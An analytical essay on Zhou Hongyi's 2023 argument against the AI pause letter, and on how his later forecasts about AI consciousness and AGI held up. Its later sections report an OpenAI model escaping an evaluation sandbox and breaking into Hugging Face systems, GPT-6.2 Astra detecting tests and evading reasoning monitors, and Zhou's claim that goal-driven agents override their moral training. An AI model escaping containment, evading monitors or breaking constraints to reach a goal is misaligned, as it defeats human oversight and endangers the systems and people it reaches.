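# Zhou Hongyi's 2023 case against pausing AI: "not developing is the greatest insecurity"

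## What Zhou Hongyi said in March 2023, and what he was answering

On 30 March 2023 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360 Security Technology (known abroad as Qihoo 360), posted on the microblogging platform Weibo to oppose a proposal that AI companies stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He wrote that large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce and work with language) were about to bring a new industrial revolution. He said that China was about two years behind the best of them, that it was too early to worry about the risks, and that not developing them was "the greatest insecurity", in the translation China Daily printed. But in the same post he also forecast that models a few generations ahead would become conscious, and he admitted that nobody knew how to handle the security problems AI would bring.

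### The pause letter

The proposal came from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks to humanity. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was the newest model from the American company OpenAI, released earlier that month. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

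The signatories wanted work on existing systems to continue, with the aim of making them more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, and the letter explicitly ruled out "a pause on AI development in general". Labs and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. Systems built to the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Over the same period, the signatories wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and make someone liable for harm that AI causes. The letter gave no measure of a model's power, so a lab close to GPT-4's level would have had to judge for itself whether the pause applied. If Zhou's own estimate was right, every Chinese developer in March 2023 was well below that level and could have carried on training.

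The signatories based their case for a pause on four questions. Should people let machines fill their information channels with "propaganda and untruth"? Should they automate all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of their civilisation? The signatories thought that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. They also complained of an "out-of-control race", but they meant a race between AI labs and named no country, whereas Zhou would reply in terms of countries.

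The institute's web page is dated 22 March, but the letter became public on Wednesday 29 March, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt* (2023) confirms. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that someone shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and that pranksters or people with worse motives added false names before the list was ready. The letter later gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The Chinese site 创头条 had a full translation, *公开信全文* (2023), online by 10:21 on the morning of 30 March, with a note giving the original headline as "Musk's open letter". Zhou's answer was in the news before six that evening.

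### Zhou and his company

Zhou had a reputation as a fighter. Science and Technology Daily's 2014 profile, *周鸿祎 从红衣斗士到平民英雄* ("Zhou Hongyi: from fighter in red to people's hero"), follows him from a job at the Founder Group to his own internet company, 3721, and then to the presidency of Yahoo China. At 360 he beat the established antivirus sellers, Rising and Kingsoft, by giving his software away, and later had commercial disputes with Tencent and Baidu. He listed the company in New York on 30 March 2011; by 2023 its shares traded in Shanghai. In 2014, after a three-month retreat, he told his staff that 360 would stop trying to become an internet giant and concentrate on security.

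Zhou was also a member of the 14th National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body that meets each spring alongside the legislature and cannot pass laws. Jiemian News' *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech* reports that he used the 2023 session to call for closer work between technology companies and scientific institutions, and for open-source projects to build large models. So he was already lobbying for a bigger Chinese effort some weeks before anyone asked him about a pause.

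His company also had a product to promote. On 29 March, the day the letter came out, Zhou demonstrated a chatbot that 360 had built at a digital security conference. According to Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Demonstrates Self-developed AI Language Model*, an audience member asked how many goals Lionel Messi had scored for Argentina. The chatbot answered 100, and gave the same answer when Zhou prompted it to try again. The correct figure was 102. Zhou compared the model to a child and said his engineers would take it back to the lab. He then asked it why anyone should pause the training of GPT-5, and it replied with that day's news about Musk and the six-month halt. So Zhou knew of the letter by then and already thought it was about GPT-5, which the signatories never mentioned.

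Zhou stressed that he was showing a prototype, not launching a product, Yicai Global (2023) reported. On 30 March, the day of the Weibo post, 360's shares rose by 10 percent, the most the exchange allows in a day, before closing up 2.4 percent at 16.85 yuan. Yicai Global attributed the rise to the demonstration. The company expected a net loss of 2.5 billion yuan (about $362 million) for 2022, on revenue down 13 percent. It planned to build the model into its browser as a personal assistant, with office software to follow.

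Zhou plainly had a commercial reason to want enthusiasm for Chinese language models, but it is less clear that he had a commercial reason to fear the pause. 360's chatbot was far below the GPT-4 threshold, and a six-month pause at OpenAI would, if anything, have helped 360 catch up. His commercial interest is a reason to check his claims about China's prospects carefully, but it does little to explain why he opposed the letter.

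### The post of 30 March

Two state-run newspapers and one in Hong Kong reported the post in English. The fullest account is Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). China Daily ran a short item on its website, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023), and a longer article on Chinese technology companies, in which executives from iFlytek and Baidu also favored continuing AI development. Jiang covered the post for the South China Morning Post in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*. None of these reporters printed Zhou's original Chinese, and each picked different sentences, so any reconstruction relies on English-language reports and the order of his points is uncertain.

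The "Thursday" in the longer China Daily article is 30 March. It can look like 6 April because a copy of the article was republished on 7 April, but the other executives in it were speaking that same Thursday at the Boao Forum, which met in the last week of March.

Zhou's largest claim was economic. He said "GPT", by which he often meant large language models in general, would lead a new industrial revolution more significant than the invention of the internet, or, in China Daily's version, the internet and the iPhone. It would sharply raise productivity, which would make a country more competitive, so China had to catch up. Global Times quoted him calling GPT "the greatest tool of this era", one that would let ordinary people take on professional skills. Working with computers, he said, they would become "Homo sapiens 2.0".

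Jiang translated Zhou's assessment of China's position roughly as "We are in all honesty two years away from where GPT-4 currently is," and the other reporters give the same figure. A few days earlier Zhou had said two to three years, and at the demonstration he had set 360 the goal of closing the gap within 24 months, which may have influenced the figure in his post. In June, at the launch of 360's own model, he said that Chinese developers were catching up with GPT-4 far faster than expected, according to Jiemian News' *360 releases Smart Brain*.

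Three of the four reports put the two-year estimate next to Zhou's remark that it was too early to worry about the risks, but the translations connect the two differently. China Daily's longer article uses "therefore", making Chinese companies' two-year lag the reason that worry is premature. Liu uses only "and", while Global Times puts the remark in a separate sentence. If "therefore" is accurate, Zhou was arguing that China could postpone the question because its own models were still weak. Otherwise, he may have meant that nobody anywhere needed to worry yet, which is a much bolder claim about GPT-4 and its successors.

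It is also unclear exactly what Zhou said about human will. Global Times quoted the letter's questions about propaganda and nonhuman minds, then presented as Zhou's reply that the evolution of AI was "no longer subject to individual will". China Daily quoted him as saying that the industrial revolution will come "whether people are willing or not". These may be two sentences from the post or two translations of the same one. Either way, he was telling the signatories that neither they nor anyone else could still make the choice they wanted to make.

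Only Jiang, in the South China Morning Post, reported the darker part of Zhou's post. Zhou predicted that the versions from GPT-6 to GPT-8 would "develop consciousness, and even evolve into a new species". He asked how humans should deal with the security challenges that AI would bring, and answered that "no one has a definitive answer". The closest Global Times came to this was a line about something "beyond human imagination" on GPT's evolutionary path, and China Daily left it out of both its pieces. Readers of the state newspapers therefore saw a businessman brushing aside foreign alarm ("dismissed concerns" was Liu's phrase), not one who expected a new species and had no plan for it.

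Zhou had already made many of these points on 25 March, four days before the letter became public, at the China Development Forum, an annual conference organised by a research centre of China's cabinet. According to China Banking News, he spoke there of a new industrial revolution, the comparison with the internet and the iPhone, and the gap of two to three years, and made his remarks about consciousness in GPT-6 to GPT-8. He also warned that models might come to upgrade themselves and that humans would face "unpredictable security challenges". Judging from reports of the two occasions, the letter seems to have prompted him to add that it was too early to worry, that a moratorium would not hold China back, and that the real insecurity was in not developing.

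### Translating the central sentence

Reporters put that last claim into English in three ways.

| Report | English wording | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Global Times | "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development" | Direct quotation |
| Liu | not developing these models would be "the biggest risk to security" | Paraphrase |
| China Daily, longer article | not developing "(GPT-4 and related technology)" poses "the greatest insecurity" | Paraphrase |

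The sources differ on what is not being developed. Liu has "these models". The longer China Daily article adds GPT-4 and related technology in brackets, which suggests that an editor supplied the object and Zhou had written only "not developing". Global Times gives no object either. If Zhou gave none, his remark is about more than chatbots, because *fazhan* (发展), the usual Chinese word for development, also refers to a country's economic development.

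"Security" is also ambiguous. It almost certainly translates *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety, meaning freedom from accident or harm, and security, meaning protection from adversaries. An English translator has to choose one. The letter's signatories were mostly worried about safety, specifically systems slipping out of their makers' control. In Global Times' version, Zhou prefaced his sentence by saying that he was in the security business, where the threat comes from attackers. In Chinese, he could use the same word to answer a worry about safety with a claim about national strength.

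Chinese readers would also have recognised the pairing of development and security. Jie, a political scientist at Peking University, recalls in *理论視野下的安全与发展*, an essay on security and development in theory, that in October 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee made "coordinating development and security" part of the guiding thought for the country's next five-year plan. Jie describes one possible relation in which each strengthens the other and is its precondition, and Zhou's sentence fits it neatly. We can only guess whether he meant the echo, though as a member of a national advisory body he would have known the formula. "The greatest insecurity" is the clumsiest of the three translations and probably the best, because its awkward wording keeps the contradiction of a security man who finds the danger in holding back.

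### The moratorium and AGI

In Jiang's translation, Zhou wrote that he did not think "this", which Jiang explained in brackets as a moratorium on GPT development, would "hinder China from developing its own large language models". Global Times opened its article with much the same claim, but oddly worded it as one about the "potential risks" of GPT-5. The insecurity Zhou warned of would come from China's own failure to build, whatever the Americans decided to do.

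In the four reports, Zhou does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, or predict when it would arrive. His forecast was about consciousness, and he tied it to version numbers rather than years. *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023) reported that in February, five weeks earlier, he had expected ChatGPT to acquire a self-awareness that would threaten the human race within two to three years. The March post, as Jiang quoted it, did not repeat that deadline.

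## The argument that not developing is the greatest insecurity, and how China received it

Zhou never set out his case as a formal argument, but the English reports of his post contain enough of the steps to put one together:

1. Large models will transform productivity.
2. Productivity decides how strong a country is.
3. A country that falls behind is insecure.
4. China is behind, by about two years.
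5. The dangers belong to systems that China does not yet have.
6. So China must not stop.

Zhou made the listed claims about productivity and the two-year lag in nearly these words, though he spoke of a country's "competitiveness" rather than its strength. The link between falling behind and insecurity spells out his slogan. The claim about where the dangers lie depends on the word "therefore" in China Daily's longer article. If the translator added that word, Zhou may not have meant to make that claim.

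Most of Zhou's argument is forecasting. Nobody in March 2023 could observe how large models would affect productivity, how productivity would then affect national power, or at what level of capability the serious dangers would begin. His estimate of the lag was about the present, so people could check it. The word "greatest" is a value judgment. Zhou was ranking a country's weakness above every other danger from AI, and someone who cared more about losing control of the technology could accept all his forecasts and still want China to stop.

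### Productivity, strength and falling behind

Chinese academics made the middle steps of the argument at greater length. In *A Reshaped World?*, scholars at Huaqiao University argue that a breakthrough in science and technology gives a country an advantage over its rivals, and that AI has already sped up production and partly changed how wars are fought. They add that whoever sets a chatbot's algorithms can influence what it tells people, a kind of power that Zhou left out and that they call "discursive power".

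It is less obvious that national strength depends on having the best models. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee to distinguish a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity for diffusion, meaning how well it spreads new technology through its economy. If diffusion matters more, most of the productivity Zhou hoped for would come from getting existing models into factories, hospitals and offices, and the signatories of the pause letter did not object to that. Zhou partly conceded the point in May 2023, when Zhang and Yang interviewed him for *环球时报专访AI业内人士* ("Global Times interviews AI insiders"). He gave GPT-4 a score of 100 and many Chinese models 60 or 70, but said the gap would no longer be obvious once companies applied the models to particular industries.

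The step from falling behind to insecurity has problems too. Zhou's slogan fits cases where development and security strengthen each other, but Jie points out that if they always did, nobody would need to coordinate them. They also compete for resources. Jie's example is the Soviet Union, which put too much into arms and heavy industry and suffered for it in the long run. When a country grows strong enough that others feel threatened, they may also try to hold it back, while the country itself comes to believe it needs more and more to feel secure. Jie is writing about states in general and does not discuss AI, but if he is right, a country can develop quickly and end up feeling less secure.

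### Two meanings of *anquan*

The May interview has Zhou's slogan in Chinese, which uses *anquan*, the word for both safety and security. Zhou told Zhang and Yang that AI would bring some *anquan* challenges. His example was data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data so that the finished model has hidden harmful abilities. He then said, "But the greatest *bu anquan* is not developing AI," using the negative (不安全), which can mean either "unsafe" or "insecure". The first statement is about something wrong inside a system and the second is about a country's position, but the wording doesn't mark the change in meaning.

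The same blurring of safety and security appears in *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), a China Daily opinion column in favour of the pause. The column's English summary of the letter changes "safety protocols" to "a security agreement" and "safe" to "secure". The columnist most likely worked from a Chinese version.

Zhou mostly replaced the letter's question with one about national strength. If he meant safety, he needed to show that building stronger models makes accidents less likely, perhaps because researchers can only learn to control systems they have. That is a respectable argument, but none of the reporters attributes it to him. If he meant security, he may well have been right, but the signatories were worried about harm from the systems themselves, and a powerful country can lose control of its own AI as easily as a weak one. Propaganda is a partial exception,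 since a country with its own models depends less on foreign ones for the information its citizens receive, though domestic models can produce just as many falsehoods.

### The best reply for Zhou

A better defence of the slogan, drawn from Zhou's own field of cybersecurity, is that a country without the technology cannot defend itself against those who have it. Zhou has since made this case himself, telling China Daily (2024) that traditional security methods were inadequate against AI-enhanced attacks and that defenders would have to use AI too. In May 2025 he called the approach "using models to control models", according to Huanqiu's *2025上合组织论坛* (2025), a report on an AI forum in Tianjin. By then he was also warning that a company's AI agent might send an important email by mistake or halt a production line, and he proposed specialised security models as the remedy. 360 had trained one,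 so he was again recommending something his company made.

The defence argument is stronger now than in 2023. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2026) cites the "extraordinary cybersecurity capabilities" of Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, as evidence that US companies have regained some of their advantage over Chinese ones. In a report on US-China competition, JPMorganChase says that Mythos can find software flaws that the best human experts had missed, and warns that this could widen the gap between countries "overnight", leaving banks, power grids and hospitals exposed. A government that falls behind in this way has good reason to want its own model.

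This argument supports refusing to stop alone, but the signatories wanted every key actor to pause under a verifiable arrangement, so China's rivals would have had to stop as well. Zhou could have replied that he did not trust any such arrangement. That would have been a fair objection, since the signatories did not explain how verification would work, but he does not raise it in the reports of his post.

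Other countries can use the same argument. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned US senators that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) dispute this warning in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. If Altman must hurry because of China and Zhou because of OpenAI, both countries end up with more powerful systems, and neither is obviously safer from the other.

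### What a six-month pause would have done to the gap

Zhou wrote that a moratorium would not hinder China. Some simple arithmetic suggests that he could have gone further and said it would help.

A Chinese lab that was 24 months behind GPT-4 when the pause began would still be 18 months behind it after six months of normal work. It would stay well below the letter's threshold, so it could comply fully without pausing its work. The Future of Life Institute itself said the call concerned "a very small pool of actors".

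Now suppose that the leaders stop for the six months and the Chinese lab keeps its pace. The leaders reach every level above GPT-4 six months later than they otherwise would, while the follower gets there when it always would have. Counting in months from the start of the pause:

| Level reached | Leaders, no pause | Leaders, with pause | Follower | Lag, no pause | Lag, with pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
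| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| A year's progress beyond GPT-4 | 12 | 18 | 36 | 24 | 18 |
| Two years' progress beyond GPT-4 | 24 | 30 | 48 | 24 | 18 |

The calculation assumes that all developers gain the same capabilities in the same order, and that Zhou's two-year estimate is correct. It also assumes that the leaders actually stop and then resume at their old speed. If they spent the six months improving their data and methods on smaller models, they might restart faster, and the follower would gain less.

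When asked whether other countries would catch up, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was not long enough. On these numbers that is true, but the pause would shorten the lag by a quarter, to 18 months. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis complained at the time in a blog post, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, that setting the threshold at GPT-4 gave OpenAI's competitors time to improve their own products. He was writing about companies, but the same logic applies to countries.

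A pause might also have lasted longer than six months, because the institute expected governance work to take longer and a government that imposed a moratorium could have extended it. A 12-month pause would have cut the lag to 12 months. After 24 months, the follower would have caught up with GPT-4 and reached the threshold itself.

The most doubtful assumption is that the follower keeps its pace. Toner, Xiao and Ding argue that Chinese labs relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad, and they compare them to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. If the leaders slow down, the follower probably does too, and if it also loses six months, its lag returns to 24 months. But that loss might come late, because a lab two years behind still has two years of other people's work to absorb. Zhou made a similar point to Zhang and Yang, saying that the training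 frameworks were open source and the technical direction was clear, even though the data and training methods remained secret.

On most of these assumptions, a six-month pause would have left China no further behind and possibly a little closer, so a Chinese nationalist had a decent reason to sign the letter. The signatories, in turn, could have accepted that "China must not stop" during the pause they proposed.

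### Too early to worry, with conscious machines on the way

Zhou's advice not to worry yet is hard to reconcile with his forecast, which Jiang reported, that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would develop consciousness and perhaps become a new species. GPT-6 was only two versions away from the model he was writing about.

Zhou was predicting what OpenAI's models would become, and a new species would be a problem for China whoever made it. He could say that he meant only China, whose own models were too weak to be dangerous, but that wouldn't address this risk. If anything, a country with no say in how the most advanced systems are built has reason to worry sooner.

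Zhang and Yang also interviewed Bi Qi, chief expert at China Telecom, who thought the time for a pause was still far off because ChatGPT reasoned much worse than people do and had no drive of its own. He said an AI that could teach and motivate itself might be a nightmare for humanity, but he thought it was a long way off. Bi could therefore say "too early" without contradicting himself. Zhou could not make the same argument, because he expected the alarming systems within a few versions.

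Zhou's admission that nobody knew how to handle AI's security challenges makes waiting look even worse. In May 2023 Liang Zheng, a governance researcher at Tsinghua University, described the general problem, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao. Regulators cannot predict a technology's effects before it appears, and once it has appeared, action is often too late or too expensive. Liang was fairly relaxed about this. Carmakers fitted brakes before cars went on mass sale, he said, and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. But he admitted that generative AI was moving unusually fast, and gradual fixes over a century offer little reassurance to someone who, like Zhou, expects a new species by GPT-8.

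### Reactions in China

Other prominent people in China spoke against slowing down, though in the reports they did not use Zhou's security argument. At the Boao Forum on the day of his post, Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech technology company iFlytek, said that nobody could stop or reverse a technology once it had advanced, according to China Daily. She also wanted more work on AI that is "safe, controllable and benefits human beings". Shen Dou of Baidu, which had just launched the chatbot Ernie Bot, urged Chinese companies to act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much, but he was talking about business strategy, and the newspaper does not quote him on the letter. Jin Xianmin, a physicist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, objected to the letter on principle and told Global Times that human civilisation should be able to move forward.

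On 3 April, four days after printing Zhou's dismissal, China Daily ran a column calling for someone to press the "suspension button" for giant AI systems as the only way to stop them from becoming uncontrollable. This suggests that editors at state newspapers had no orders to oppose the letter, though an opinion column is not government policy. In May, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Liang works, published a short item titled *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023). Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sits on the institute's academic committee.

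Some Chinese researchers and entrepreneurs had signed the letter, and several gave different reasons in the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, did not agree with everything in the letter but hoped for a better way to coordinate the big companies. Zhao Yaxiong, who runs a software start-up, thought it was a dangerous sign that people were asking ChatGPT to grade research papers. Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong mainly wanted universities to have time to adapt their assignments and exams.

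Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University expected AI to advance on a timeline as short as Zhou's, but he took the opposite view of the pause. He told the South China Morning Post that people had only "a couple of years" before AI grew beyond their imagination, and that they could not simply pray for a stronger AI to have compassion for them.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI ethics, was probably the best-known Chinese signatory. He told Wenhui Bao that companies were rushing to build large models while few of them talked about preventing the risks, and that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He considered a six-month pause necessary, and better than no preparation at all, but too short to think the risks through and guard against them. He called the models information processing that merely looks intelligent, with no real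 understanding, whereas Zhou opposed the pause even though he expected machines to become conscious. Zeng was concerned about what people were already doing with the technology, such as producing false information and giving it responsibilities it could not bear.

He has since become more worried about the long term. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes him warning the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. In February 2026 he discussed machines more capable than humans in an interview that China Daily headlined *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026).

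### The survey

Zeng also helped run the only sizeable Chinese survey taken in the first days after the letter. Two institutes where he works put a questionnaire online and had 566 anonymous responses from most of China's provinces by 4 April 2023. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence published the results as *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), with Zeng as first author.

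| Answer on the pause | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| For pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% |
| For pausing all research on large models for six months | 5.65% |
| Against a pause | 30.57% |
| Doubted that a pause would work | 29.51% |

About 7 percent of the respondents are missing from these figures. The authors add together the two groups in favour of some pause, which gives 33.04 percent, a lead of about 14 people over the opponents. They do not say how they found their respondents, 92 percent of whom had already heard of "giant AI models", so the figures cannot represent Chinese public opinion. Zeng had signed the letter himself, and people who knew his work may have been more likely both to answer and to agree with him. The figures show at most that informed Chinese opinion was divided.

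The reasons people gave are more useful for judging Zhou's argument. Those who opposed or doubted a pause mostly said that large models do more good than harm, that China could develop and regulate them at the same time, that nobody could really stop development, or that the models were overrated. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence does not list national security among the main objections. Some respondents did mention competition between nations, but as a reason for pausing, because they thought it made large models dangerous.

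Americans seem to have been keener on a pause. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, a study of students at elite Chinese universities, cites an estimate by the research group Rethink Priorities that 51 percent of US adults would support a pause and 25 percent would oppose it. Some of the difference may come from the questions, because Zeng's respondents could say that a pause would not work instead of taking a side.

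Zeng's respondents agreed much more about regulation. 90.81 percent said that every large model used in "social services" should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. So did 81.43 percent of the people working on large models, although 45.71 percent of that group opposed the pause. But the question was about models already in use, and someone could want strict rules for those and still agree with Zhou that China should keep training new ones.

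## His forecasts of machine consciousness and AGI, and his later view of the danger

Between February 2023 and February 2024 Zhou made three large forecasts about AI, each with a date or a version number attached.

| Date | Forecast | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2023 | ChatGPT is likely to develop a self-awareness that threatens the human race | Two to three years: February 2025 to February 2026 |
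| 25 and 30 March 2023 | The models from GPT-6 to GPT-8 will become conscious and turn into a new life form or species | No date; at the latest, when GPT-8 appears |
| 17 February 2024 | AGI "possibly within one or two years" | February 2025 to February 2026 |

### Self-awareness by February 2026

Zhou seems to have based the first forecast on the size of the models. According to Shi's report, he expected hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to give ChatGPT abilities that its designers could not predict. Large models did surprise their makers, but a model can have unexpected abilities without having a self.

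Nobody can check whether ChatGPT is conscious, but a threat to the human race should be visible. A fair test of Zhou's forecast is whether ChatGPT had endangered people on a large scale in pursuit of its own aims by 23 February 2026. It had not, so the forecast failed.

The closest event to what Zhou had forecast came five months late, in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its most advanced models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, during an evaluation of its security skills. The model exploited a flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some people took this as a sign that AI had "awakened" and others thought OpenAI had staged the incident, according to *智能体时代，如何保障安全* (2026), a video programme on the website of the Communist Party journal Qiushi with Zhou as its guest. By October,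 Zhou was explaining such incidents without attributing them to an awakening. He said the models had been given a target to attack and had found ways to score that no human would have thought of.

### Consciousness by version number

Zhou's second forecast is harder to judge because there is no agreed test for consciousness. In *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness"), Peking University professor Lin (2025) calls consciousness an unsolved riddle. He divides it into awareness of oneself and one's surroundings, and subjective experience, such as the sourness of a lemon, which no physical description fully conveys. He mentions surveys in which most of the public thought chatbots were conscious and most experts thought they were not. The public's view is closer to Zhou's, but opinion surveys can't settle whether he is right.

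Researchers can, however, measure whether a model detects that it is being tested, by mixing tests with real tasks and counting how often it tells them apart. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. They matter for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. But a model can recognise a test from clues, such as a suspiciously tidy task, whether or not it experiences anything. Zhou was partly right if "self-awareness" means only that a model has information about its own situation, but OpenAI's findings are not evidence for or against a model having experiences.

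The version numbers also make Zhou's forecast hard to test. GPT-6 models exist, but OpenAI had not released GPT-7 or GPT-8 by early December 2026. If Zhou meant that every model from GPT-6 onwards would be conscious, the forecast already applies to GPT-6, and nobody has shown that GPT-6 is conscious. If he meant that consciousness would emerge at some point by GPT-8, the forecast cannot be proved wrong until GPT-8 is released. OpenAI also chooses the version numbers and could call a modest improvement GPT-8.

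Zhou has since made the "new species" half of the forecast much easier to satisfy. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he applied the phrase to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions, according to 东方财富网's *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026* (2026). In October he again called models and agents a "species", this time because their calculations are partly random, unlike those of ordinary software. The new species has arrived by that standard, but something very like it already existed in March 2023, since GPT-4's output was also partly random.

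He did better with his warning, which China Banking News reported from his speech of 25 March 2023, that models might come to upgrade themselves. By October 2026 this was a major topic in the industry, known as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Zhou thought nobody had a mature method for it yet, though OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting progress. His forecast was cautious, since he had only said "may", but it pointed to a real development.

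### AGI within one or two years

The third forecast followed OpenAI's release of Sora, which generates videos of up to a minute from written descriptions. Zhou thought that once AI was connected to cameras and had watched every film and every video on YouTube and TikTok, it would understand the world far better than it could from text. He therefore forecast AGI "possibly within one or two years" rather than in ten or twenty, according to the translation in Global Times' *Sora showcases potential of AI technology* (2024). Some retellings shorten this to "one year", but Shan (2024), in *Sora's Surge*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, also gives "one or two", citing The Paper. The fairest deadline for the forecast is therefore February 2026.

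Zhou did not define AGI. One reasonable test is whether the heads of leading laboratories, who would gain a good deal from announcing AGI, thought it existed by then. They did not think so even months later. The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, still expected AGI to take another two to three years. Hassabis uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity.

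Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. On 25 November 2026 Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of reaching it before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. So even Minimal AGI had not been reached by then, and Zhou's forecast was too early. But if Hassabis is right, AGI will come about five years after Sora, which is closer to Zhou's one or two years than to the ten or twenty he was arguing against.

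Zhou has more or less ruled out saving the forecast by choosing an easy definition of AGI. In October 2026 he called it a sleight of hand for American companies to declare that the AGI era had begun by lowering the standard from an AI as brilliant as Einstein to one that, with agents attached, can probably outdo an ordinary person.

### From "too early to worry" to asking for regulation

After March 2023 Zhou stopped saying that it was too early to worry, though for a time he still described the largest danger as distant. An undated interview on the website of the broker uSmart probably comes from this early period, since in it he compares the state of AI to that of the internet in 1995. Asked whether AI might one day control or enslave people, he said that the risk existed but was very small and fairly remote, and was no reason to stop development. He called it AI's largest and most distant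 security problem. He also said that solving AI's security problems would be 360's mission for the next five years.

In March 2024 he raised the subject at the annual meeting of the national advisory body he belongs to. According to China Daily's *Adviser urges focus on AI security* (2024), he wanted China to draft security standards for large models and evaluate them to prevent their misuse or exploitation. His examples were fraud with realistic fake video and attacks on a country's political and security systems. A year earlier he had argued that development was the way to be secure, but in other remarks, which 360 reprinted alongside the China Daily article, he said China should also take model security seriously early on to avoid being held back in future international competition.

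That November Zhou became chairman of the World Internet Conference's first AI committee, whose work includes technical standards and international governance. 任 and 杨 (2024), in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, report that he was the only entrepreneur elected to chair a committee. In the same interview he said specialised models for particular industries were the right course for China, while others kept building ever larger models to explore what he called humanity's "sea of stars".

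In May 2025, at the Tianjin forum where he promoted "using models to control models", Zhou also gave his views on regulation. Huanqiu reports that he wanted regulators to set common technical standards and a firm minimum of security, but to show some tolerance for companies whose products go wrong because of the nature of the technology. He based this tolerance on the "safe harbour" rules of the early internet, which shielded websites from some liability for what their users posted. His example was hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. He said that it misleads people but also gives models the imagination that helps scientists design drug molecules and predict protein structures.

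This is a reasonable case for not punishing every error. It is also convenient for anyone who sells AI models, and it fits poorly with his own warning that day that a hallucinating agent could stop a production line. A drug researcher can check a molecule before anyone makes it, but factory staff may not discover an agent's mistake until the machines stop.

### The interview of October 2026

By the summer of 2026 Zhou was describing the danger in stronger terms. He called the Hugging Face break-in a key watershed for AI safety, according to 新浪网's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026). He gave his fullest account on 14 October in *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), an interview with Liu Xiangming, co-founder of the technology news site TMTPost, who has known him for almost thirty years. Zhou said that loss of control was inevitable and that the only question was how much harm it would do. He said an escaped tiger endangers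 its owner, while an escaped mouse is just gone.

TMTPost's introduction gives four developments as his grounds for certainty:

- Models have become agents, which can press buttons and run production lines.
- Systems such as Anthropic's Mythos find software flaws faster and better than people do.
- Developers can distil the experience of human hackers into agents. A hacker who scores 100 is rare, Zhou said, but an agent that scores 80 can be copied a thousand times and never sleeps.
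- AI is beginning to improve itself, and he compared it to a virus that evolves faster than doctors can find drugs.

In the conversation itself, Zhou concludes from these four points only that AI now has great destructive power. His case for inevitability is a separate argument about why agents go wrong. Criminals may misuse them, and hallucination makes them err at random, but he is most worried about ordinary agents doing their jobs. Developers train models by rewarding them for reaching a goal. An agent is useless without a goal, but Zhou argues that having one gives it something like a will. If the goal is strong enough, it overrides the moral training that developers have added, and the agent will use any means that work. A long task might take ten steps, one of which may conflict with what people want.

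For this reason he called it a misunderstanding to think that a machine without consciousness cannot hurt anyone. In 2023 Bi Qi of China Telecom had thought it too early for a pause, partly because ChatGPT had no drive of its own. Zhou in effect answers that people supply the drive whenever they set a task. This is a good answer, and it makes his own forecasts about consciousness much less important to the question of danger. He still mentioned a report about a "pain vector" in models, which supposedly break their restraints when abuse causes them extreme distress, and he left open what that might mean.

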